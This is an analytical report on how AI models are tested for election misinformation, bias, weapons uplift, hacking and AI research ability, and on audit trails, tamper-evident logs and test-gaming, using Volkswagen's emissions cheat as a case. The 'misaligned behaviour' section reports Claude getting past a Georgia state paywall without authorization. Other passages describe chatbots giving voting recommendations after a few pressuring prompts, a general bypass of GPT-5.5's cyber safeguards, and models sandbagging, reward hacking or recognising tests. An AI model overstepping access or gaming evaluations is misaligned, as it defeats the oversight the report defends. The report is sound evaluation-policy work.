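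NPR covered the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The researchers had put some of their questions to Claude through an API, which programmers use to build a model into their own products. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

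Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a model without its usual instructions and filters is a different product from the one most voters use. But the company said only that the safeguards "may" have been inactive, and the nonprofit's comparison was internal, so readers have to take somebody's word. Either party could settle the question by running a few hundred questions through each interface, which would easily distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in seven. The API result matters regardless, because other companies build products on the API and their users may get the same wrong answers.

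NPR ran a separate test in which reporters posed as voters in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot but Gemini gave some of the invented voters a list of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that requests for voting recommendations appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September. To judge the harm, we need to know whether a rule fails under mild pressure, which an outsider can test, and how often real users apply that pressure, which only the company can count.

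Outside tests of the same subject can also give very different results. In May 2026, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This doesn't contradict the 13.9%, because the two groups asked different questions and tested different sets of products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments, and did better than ordinary search engines. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a tester who uses only one account may miss answers that other people see.

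Errors in voting information deserve outside checks, even though other factual errors don't. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that election rules differ among 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election, so a model can easily give an answer for the wrong place or year. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them might have discovered the mistake too late to register, and correcting the answer afterward would not have restored that vote. Repeating the test costs little, so election officials or nonprofits could do it before each deadline. Publicity also seems to help. After NPR contacted the companies, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Anthropic said it had recently updated the instructions Claude follows on its website when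 people ask for voting advice.

### Discrimination

The voting test also found that 32% of responses to questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Individual users could hardly have noticed this unequal treatment, because a Spanish speaker who got no answer would have had no reason to think that an English speaker would do better. The Spanish test covered only four questions in three states, so the gap might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

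Software is very good at finding such gaps if someone decides to look. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 50% of younger applicants and 48% of equally qualified older ones. No applicant could detect this. A tester would need about 10,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Processing that many would take a human recruiter years and a computer perhaps a day. The tester would need fewer applications if each CV were submitted twice with only the age changed.

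The result of a bias test applies only to the system as the tester set it up. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) warns that a model may behave differently depending on where and how someone uses it. An employer that screens applicants with a model writes its own instructions, chooses a cut-off score and has its own mix of applicants. A developer that tested the model with different instructions could honestly report no bias while the employer's version rejected older people.

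Tlaie and Farrell suggest giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals. An evaluator could then measure which features of an application most influence the model's decision, or erase its internal representation of gender and see whether its decisions change. These tests might reveal a bias that ordinary questions miss, but they wouldn't settle what counts as fair. Some people want a tool to select each group at the same rate, while others want its error rates to be the same for each group. When groups differ in their average qualifications, a tool usually can't do both.

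Tools that help decide who gets a job or a loan can cause serious harm that stays hidden, so developers' own testing is not enough for them. This standard is stricter than the AI Act's. Because assessors are in short supply, the EU could start by requiring outside tests for the most widely used systems.

### Privacy leaks

A model can repeat personal information from its training data, such as a private phone number. The developer is usually the better tester for this risk because it has the training data and can check the model's answers for exact matches. An outsider often can't tell whether a plausible phone number in an answer came from the training data.

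People whose personal information is leaked by a model may never find out, and the company can't undo the disclosure. A developer that finds a leak may also have to retrain an expensive model, so it has some reason not to search too hard. An outsider could check the developer's work by adding invented personal records to the training data and trying to extract them from the trained model. If the outsider extracted records after the developer's test had found no leaks, regulators would have good reason to require more outside testing.

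A model that reads a customer's email may reveal something to the wrong colleague. Planted records don't help test for this risk because it depends on who is allowed to see what in the customer's office, so the customer has to test for it there.

### Children and distressed users

Automated tests can easily check whether a chatbot responds well when a user says they want to hurt themselves. The tester sends a few hundred versions of the message, and a second model marks the replies. Harm that builds up over weeks of conversation is much harder to test for. A lonely teenager might come to depend on a chatbot, or a chatbot might agree with a person who has delusions, even though no single reply breaks a rule.

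A second model can play a teenager, but it will behave as its designers imagine a teenager would. Researchers can't ethically give distressed children a chatbot they suspect is harmful to see what happens. Children may not recognise the harm or tell an adult. The developer has the real conversations and could learn a lot from them, but it may earn more when people talk to its product for longer.

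Developers' own testing is not enough here. Independent clinicians should choose some of the test scenarios and review a sample of real conversations with names removed. If the simulated conversations predicted what the clinicians found in real ones, developers could run more tests alone. This conclusion is based more on the criteria than on measurements, and good studies of real users could overturn it.

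### Biological and chemical weapons

Most automated biology tests score a model's answers to questions. A high score shows that the model can give a lot of accurate information about subjects such as viruses. But someone trying to make a weapon would also have to handle living material, notice when a procedure had failed, and work out why.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a summer 2025 test of whether AI helps beginners with this practical work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the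 three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

Computer-based tests suggest a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and beginners with AI often scored close to or above human experts. A developer that relied on such tests alone would have overestimated how much its model helped beginners in a laboratory.

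Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Experts write the test questions using the right technical terms, while beginners often don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Many people also used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

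The trial is less reassuring than its main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial probably rules out a very large benefit for beginners using mid-2025 models, but not a modest one.

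Part of that reassurance may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one computer-only step, the original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants who attempted it as correct. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded in the laboratory. Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) similarly warns biosecurity professionals against relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory.

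Automated question sets can also understate risk, which is the more dangerous error. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a model that barely helps a beginner might help an expert a great deal. The trial didn't include experts, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also didn't test chemistry, so it provides little evidence about chemical weapons.

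Nobody can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model. A more realistic plan is to run automated tests on every model and an occasional trial to learn what laboratory results the scores predict. Outsiders should run or supervise the trials, since the trials are the only direct check on the developer's question sets. If a given score kept predicting the same laboratory results as models improved, developers could reasonably do more of the testing alone.

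Classified knowledge is another reason to involve a government. A developer's question set can cover only what its writers know. Government specialists may know which problems have stopped real weapons programmes, so they can better judge whether a model's answer supplies something those programmes lacked or only repeats a textbook. They could test the model on their own secure computers and tell the developer only the overall result. The developer wouldn't see any secrets, but it couldn't check the result for mistakes. A second group of scientists with security clearance should therefore review any result that would stop a release.

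Wrongly clearing a model here could contribute to many deaths, with no warning and no way to reverse the harm. Automated tests have poorly predicted what people achieve in a laboratory, so a developer's own testing is not enough to clear a capable model.

### Cyberattacks

Hacking skill is much easier to measure automatically. A tester can hide a piece of text on a protected computer, and the model passes if it retrieves the text, so no human has to judge the answer. Software can run hundreds of these tasks, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat them.

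OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do from claims about how well its safeguards resist attack. The main danger in a capability test is that it fails to draw out the model's full ability, so an outside assessor should check a developer's low scores using different tools and a larger budget. High scores need less checking because they go against the developer's interest.

For a model that has already reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, such as GPT-6 Astra, a precise capability score matters less than the model's protections.

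Safeguards are harder to test automatically because attackers adapt. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 randomly chosen attacks from a large collection and none gets through. The developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attacks in that collection would succeed. But this result is very weak evidence about whether a skilled criminal could study the safeguards for a month and invent a successful attack that isn't in the collection. After a single success, the criminal can use the method again or sell it.

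OpenAI reports that outside experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, which worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI concludes that a test of safeguards should match the attacker the company is worried about, and warns that testers with unrealistically large resources could exaggerate the danger. That warning is fair if the concern is amateurs, but less so if it is a foreign intelligence service.

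Developers' own testing is not enough for safeguards. Developers should still run automated attacks, which are an easy way to check that a weakness they fixed hasn't returned. They also employ skilled attackers who know the system better than outside testers do. But these employees' best discoveries can delay a launch, and the employees may share the designers' assumptions about where an attack would come from. Developers' own testing might become enough if, over several releases, automated attackers found nearly everything that independent human experts found.

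### Misaligned behaviour and models used inside the company

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. It might hide a mistake from its user, or get around a restriction to finish a task. Members of the public can report such behavior, but they mostly see released models doing ordinary work. Companies use their newest models internally before release, often with access to valuable code and computers.

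In October 2026, Curi and Isenstadt revealed one such incident in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (2026). Anthropic staff were using Claude for an internal statistics project that needed public data. Without being asked, the model obtained a digital pass to a Georgia state website and retrieved vote counts that the state normally charges for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). Georgia officials said the model hadn't reached the voter registration system, according to Compton's *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (2026).

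The harm was small, and Anthropic said it had since added measures to block such actions. But this incident involved a state website, so officials outside the company could confirm what had happened. If a model misbehaved only on the company's own computers, the public would learn about it only if the company or an employee disclosed it.

Tests for misalignment are also less settled than tests for hacking. A hacking test measures what a model can do, while a misalignment test has to measure what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave, and the model may behave better if it recognises the test. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators leaves open how they should assess misalignment. Neither a developer nor an outside evaluator can reasonably declare that a model has passed a test whose validity nobody has established. Outside evaluators can still help by trying different methods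 and examining what the model did during real work.

Developers have to do much of this testing themselves, because they have the logs and can monitor a model continuously. Their testing is not enough, though, because a wrong conclusion could do serious harm and outsiders would have little chance of noticing it. An outsider could hide faults and see whether the developer's team finds them, much as with hidden abilities, but success would be good evidence only that the team can find similar faults.

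### AI research ability

Developers also want to know whether their models could greatly speed up AI research, since this might make every other danger arrive sooner. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR argue that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as models improve. On their newer, harder tasks, public models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's earlier tasks gave reliable measurements only up to 16 hours.

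Longer tasks cost more to build because the tester has to pay people to do them for comparison. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including task design. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Once that happens, testers can tell that the model is ahead of those people but not how much further its abilities go.

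Software can't grade some kinds of research work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automated test that covers only coding would miss these weaknesses and might make a model look closer to replacing researchers than it is. The models' failure to design useful evaluations also gives developers reason to be wary of having them design safety tests.

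Another approach is to measure how much faster research is going. METR spent months studying this inside Anthropic with unusually deep access. It estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

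Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had probably already met it. She works at METR but was writing personally, and had not seen the unredacted report. With a range of 1.3 to 3, the company could be below or above the threshold. Better automation wouldn't resolve a disagreement like this, and a company judging a borderline result against its own threshold has an obvious interest in the answer.

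The public also can't see much of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, and arguably from the public, but not from a regulator. Developers' own testing is not enough for this risk unless their test scores come to track speed-ups measured by outsiders.

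### Raising an alarm and declaring a system safe

Developers' tests are easier to accept when used only for screening, where a bad result leads to more testing or a delay and a good result changes nothing. A clearance test might use the same questions and software, but a good result allows the company to release the model or skip another assessment.

Showing that a model is safe is harder than flagging one that may be dangerous. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 70 of them and for 90 of the 900 safe models. About 44% of the models with an alarm are dangerous, so an alarm is well worth investigating. But of the 840 models without an alarm, 30 are still dangerous. The test has usefully reduced the risk from 10% to about 3.6%, but few people would accept that chance of a catastrophe.

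To reduce the risk among cleared models to one in 1,000, the test would have to miss fewer than one in 100 dangerous models. Proving that it does so would be even harder. To be 95% confident of that miss rate, the developer would need to try the test on roughly 370 dangerous models and catch every one, and nobody has that many suitable models.

The developer's incentives matter less for screening. A company has little reason to report a false alarm that delays its own product, so outsiders can usually believe the alarms it reports. The company might make the test too easy to pass, but outsiders lose only an extra warning, provided the other assessments go ahead whatever the result. A developer can also run a screening test every night while it trains a model, long before an outside evaluator would start work.

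A screening test becomes a clearance test if a rule requires outside assessment only for models that the developer's test flags, because all other models are then cleared by the developer's test alone. The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of lighter outside assessment for models far below a threshold carries this risk. A safer rule would send every substantially more capable model to an outside assessor, and would bring that assessment forward if the developer's test flagged the model.

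Developers can reasonably rely on an automated test to rule out a risk in a few cases. If a small model can't do the simplest steps of a dangerous task, even with good tools and a large budget, it almost certainly can't do the whole task. This argument used to apply to many models, but it applies to fewer each year because leading models now pass most of the easy tests, and harder ones are expensive to build.

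Clearing a more capable model requires evidence beyond its test score. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. A checklist takes little effort and could easily become routine, but outsiders who can't see the records behind the answers still have to trust the company.

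## What records must a developer keep?

An outsider checking a developer's test needs an audit trail, meaning records complete enough to reconstruct what the developer tested, how, and with what result. Suppose a company wants to show that its new model is too weak at hacking to need extra protections. It plans to have the model attempt 100 simulated break-ins, and the model passes if its score is low enough. The audit trail should start before the company gives the model its first task and end with the decision to release the model.

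### Before the run

The company first writes down a claim that the test results could contradict, with a specific threshold. For example, it might claim that the model, with its safeguards off, will solve fewer than 20 of the 100 tasks when it can use up to 10 million tokens on each. The company also records the exact task set, the scoring rule (such as whether a partial break-in counts) and the stopping rule, which sets how many times staff will run the test and what they will do if a run crashes. Without a stopping rule, staff could rerun the test until they got a result they liked. The company then files the plan with an outside body that records when it was filed.

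Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template that would suit much of this record-keeping. It is for behavioural experiments on AI, and includes the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on tokens and retries, the rules for leaving out refusals or garbled answers, and the number of prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. A team may have good reasons to try 15 prompts, but readers should know if it kept the one that made the model look weakest.

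Vaccaro tested how much such choices matter by simulating 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to be swayed by a number they have just seen. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring in language models, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Each extra version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily run many versions and publish only one.

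Plans sometimes have to change, for instance when a task turns out to be broken. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning AI evaluations, lets evaluators depart from a registered plan if they document and justify each change. The company should also keep the old version of the plan and record whether staff had seen any scores before changing it.

### During the run

| Record | What it should contain |
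|---|---|
| Model | The exact snapshot, and which provider ran it |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and any attempts to get around them |
| Harness | The code version, prompts, tools, memory and retry rules |
| Budget | The tokens, time and reasoning effort that the model could use, and how much it used |
| Attempts | A number for every attempt, with its start, its end, and whether it finished, crashed or staff stopped it |
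| Outputs | Everything the model wrote and every action it took |
| Grading | Every mark, the grader's version and instructions, and any mark that a person changed |

A model's name is not enough to identify it. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them compresses it to save money.

NAAIMES also recommends tagging each log to show whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test. The software should assign the tag and the attempt number before the attempt starts. If staff can add the tag afterwards, they can label a worrying final run as debugging and leave it out of the results.

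*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have made a real discovery, sets a stricter rule for abandoned runs. Evaluators decide in advance how much overall risk of a false success they will accept, and every audit they start uses up part of that allowance, even if they never finish it. A safety team could adopt the same rule, so that a bad run would still count against its allowance if abandoned.

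The log should also distinguish several kinds of success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separate counts of the tasks that an AI agent attempted, completed technically, completed within the rules, and completed with confirmation from an external check. A log that recorded only "solved" or "not solved" would hide reward hacking, such as a model finding the answer in the grader's files.

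### After the run

Staff may have good reasons to exclude an attempt, such as a network failure. For each exclusion, they should record the reason, who made the decision, and whether that person knew the score. They should also report the result both with and without the excluded attempts, so readers can see whether the exclusions changed it. Corrections should leave the original entry legible, as Good Laboratory Practice requires.

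A named person then signs the result, and anyone on the team who disagrees can add a note. The last record is the release decision, with the evidence behind it and the date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks how long the team had to consider the results before release. A safety team that received the scores the night before a launch probably didn't study them carefully.

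### Why every run belongs in the log

Suppose an unsafe model passes the test 30% of the time by chance. The probability that it fails all five of five independent runs is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it passes at least one of them about 83% of the time. A team that repeated the test until the model passed would need just over three runs on average.

Selective reporting also makes a pass almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a safe model would pass 95% of the time and an unsafe one 30%. A pass on a single planned run is then about three times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, a pass is just 1.2 times as likely from the safe model, because the unsafe one would usually pass at least once. But if the log shows that the other four runs failed, the full record is about 12,000 times as likely to have come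 from the unsafe model.

This calculation assumes that chance affects each run separately. Repeating the test helps the company less if the model solves the same tasks every time, but staff who change the prompt or budget between runs have more ways to get a pass.

### Do registered plans make results more honest?

Medical researchers faced a similar temptation to emphasise whichever outcome had improved, since a heart trial might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen others. In 2000 the US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare their main outcome in advance.

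*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were registered before publication, 2 (8%) did. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Almost half of the later trials might therefore have reported a success if their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

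The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute also became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials were about as likely as earlier ones to use a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments probably weren't the reason.

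Another problem is that many of the 25 later trials probably registered after they had begun. By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of them had received their first funding before 2000. An AI developer that registers its plan halfway through testing would deserve less credit than one that registers it before the first run.

Studies in other fields have found less effect from registration. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, perhaps because researchers registered the trials they expected to succeed. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had no lower share of positive results than those that weren't preregistered, though their samples were larger. Vaccaro, however, cites other research in which preregistered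 studies reported smaller effects and more null results.

The mixed evidence suggests that filing a plan isn't enough and that somebody has to compare it with the final report. This should be easier in AI than in medicine because software can check within minutes whether the model, the task files and the number of runs in a log match the plan. A person would still have to judge whether the reasons for any changes were good.

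### How to show that nobody changed a record

A complete log is of little use if the company can quietly edit it later. Cryptographic hashes make such edits detectable. A hash is a short string that a hash function computes from a file, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

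In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41. To hide the edit, they must also change record 41 and every later record.

A Merkle tree makes it easier to check one record without seeing the others. Suppose that a log has eight records. The company hashes each of them, giving H1 to H8. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It does this again to get two, and once more to get a single hash called the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the company supplies the record and three "sibling" hashes: H4, H12 (which covers records 1 and 2) and H5678 (which covers records 5 to 8). An outsider then does the following:

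| Step | What the outsider hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 3 | H3 |
| 2 | H3 with H4 | H34 |
| 3 | H12 with H34 | H1234 |
| 4 | H1234 with H5678 | The root |

If the result matches the root the company gave earlier, record 3 was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since. The outsider doesn't need to read the other seven records. Even for a log of about a million records, the check needs only 20 sibling hashes.

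None of this helps if the company holds the only copy of the root, because it could edit a record, rebuild the whole tree in seconds and present the new root as the original. The company therefore has to give a copy of the root to a regulator or another outside body. It should do so at least daily during a test, because it can change records undetected until then.

A company can also file the hash of a confidential test plan with an outside body, to prove later that the plan existed without revealing it in advance. But it could file ten different plans and reveal only the one that matched its results. The outside body should therefore number each company's filings and require the company to account for all of them.

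Hashes expose changes that a developer makes to its log after lodging the root hash, but not false entries or runs that it never logged. If a developer tests a weaker model and records the stronger model's name, the hashes will still match. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the log, such as a signed statement from the chips that ran the test.

### How existing formats compare

Several existing formats and tools cover parts of this audit trail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who the auditors are, how the company chose and paid them, what access they had, and who reviewed their work. Reuel and colleagues' tool, Evaluation Cards, gathers the settings and sources behind published scores. Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, automatically saves the details of each run.

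| Format | What it records well | What the audit trail would add |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The auditors' expertise, access, pay and possible conflicts of interest | A log of individual runs |
| Evaluation Cards | Who reported a score, and with what settings | Pilot runs and changes made during the test |
| STREAM | The model version, safeguards, grading, and the reasoning from scores to conclusions | Failed and abandoned runs |
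| Inspect logs | Prompts, answers, scores and settings | The claim, the threshold and the release decision |

STREAM comes closest to what a reader of a safety report needs. Its 28 criteria include whether the company states what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand. But the only run count they require is the number behind the reported statistics, so a developer could truthfully report five runs and not mention five others it had dropped. STREAM also grades how well a company reports a test, so a badly designed test can still get a high grade.

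Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks in their database. They left decisions made before and during a run to separate preregistration systems, because evaluators might not adopt a tool that required them to fill in many new fields. For the same reason, the testing software should collect most of the records for an audit trail. Inspect already does much of this, but someone still has to stop the developer from deleting the files.

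Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should report results from both before and after adding safeguards. They tested several older models on chemistry questions and on realistic requests for help with chemical weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two look equally risky. The researchers didn't have the versions without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a substitute. Developers have both versions and should keep a separate log for each.

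None of these formats is compulsory in itself, and NIST also intends its draft guidance on automated evaluations for voluntary use.

### How long to keep records, and who may see them

NAAIMES tells evaluators to retain full logs but doesn't say for how long. Cryptography laboratories must keep records for at least five years, and the March text of California's AB 1405 sets a minimum of ten. For AI, it would make sense to start the period when the company withdraws the model rather than when the test is run, since harm may appear late. This doesn't work for downloadable models, which people can keep using indefinitely, so a regulator would have to set a fixed period for those.

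Storing logs costs too little to justify deleting them. A test with 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each would produce roughly 40 gigabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary phone. The developer should also keep the tested model, because nobody can repeat the test without it.

Some logs are too dangerous to publish. A biology test, for example, may contain working instructions for making a pathogen more harmful. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave such details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement about what it saw. The developer can keep a dangerous record private and still include its hash in the public tree. If a record is too dangerous to keep at all, an outsider should inspect it before the developer destroys it, because a developer could falsely claim danger to get rid of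 embarrassing evidence.

Most automated tests use invented prompts, but some use real users' conversations. The company should remove names and other identifying details from these conversations before the test, so that they never enter the log. Hashing the details isn't enough, because a computer can quickly hash every possible phone number and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to each record before hashing it prevents this. If a user later asks the company to delete a conversation, it can delete both the record and the random string. Outsiders can then still use the remaining hash to check the rest of the tree, but they can't learn anything about the user from it.

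A developer can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a record, so they are not a reason to avoid keeping it. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting confidential details, which is common in other fields. A developer could reasonably hide its best prompts and the design of its harness from competitors while showing them to an inspector. Hiding how many runs it started, finished and excluded would be much harder to justify. A competitor would learn very little from those numbers, and readers need them to know whether a reported pass was the only run or the best of five.

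## How can tampering and test-gaming be prevented or detected?

A test can mislead in four ways even when its records are complete, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

| Threat | Example | Main defences | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered results | Someone changes a bad score in the log | Tamper-evident logs; a signed statement from the chip that ran the test | Runs that the developer never logged or ran on other chips |
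| Swapped model | The company tests one version and releases another | A signed statement for the released model too; statistical comparison of answers | Customers rarely get such statements, and comparisons can miss small changes |
| Tuning to the test | The developer trains the model on the test questions | Hidden questions that an outsider keeps and replaces | The hidden questions may be poor, and the model may still recognise a test |
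| Test recognition | The product behaves well only during tests | Checks during ordinary use; review of a model's written reasoning | Rare behaviour, and recognition that leaves no trace in the reasoning |

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. The EPA's driving tests are public. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes one that lasts 1,877 seconds, covers about 11 miles on rollers and sets the car's speed at every moment. Publishing the test lets an independent laboratory repeat it fairly, but it also shows carmakers exactly what a test looks like.

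In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised that a diesel engine being designed for the American market couldn't meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and still attract enough customers. Engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognised the standard emissions test. The software let the pollution controls work properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to this account in a 2017 statement of facts with the US Department of Justice.

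In May 2006, one engineer warned that Audi's software was "pure" cheating and that Volkswagen couldn't use it in that form. That autumn, others raised objections with the head of engine development, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012, Volkswagen engineers suspected that some customers' cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system and broke parts. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests, and Volkswagen installed the new version during routine maintenance, telling customers that it would improve their cars.

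The cars passed in the United States, where carmakers run most emissions tests themselves, and in Europe, where an outside technical service is usually present. Independence didn't help because both systems relied on a predictable laboratory test, in which even an honest outsider would have measured low emissions.

### How road tests exposed the cheating

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University only about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington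 State.

On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, met the standard except on hilly roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a California state laboratory, emitting roughly half the limit or less. The researchers had checked the cars for faults and found none. The engines were already warm during the road tests, which should have kept emissions down.

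Thompson and colleagues had found a discrepancy that Volkswagen needed to explain, but they did not accuse the company of cheating and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. For more than a year, Volkswagen staff gave regulators false explanations and offered repairs that didn't address the cause. California officials ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models.

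In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers than when driven on the road. The company formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Around that time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them.

The road study had cost about $70,000. The software was in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

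Contag and colleagues later examined the engine software directly and found code that may recognise an emissions test in 406 of 926 versions, and a different kind in a Fiat. They consider such code nearly impossible to find by measuring exhaust during a test. Inspecting the software works better, but their search tool relied on knowing what Volkswagen's code looked like.

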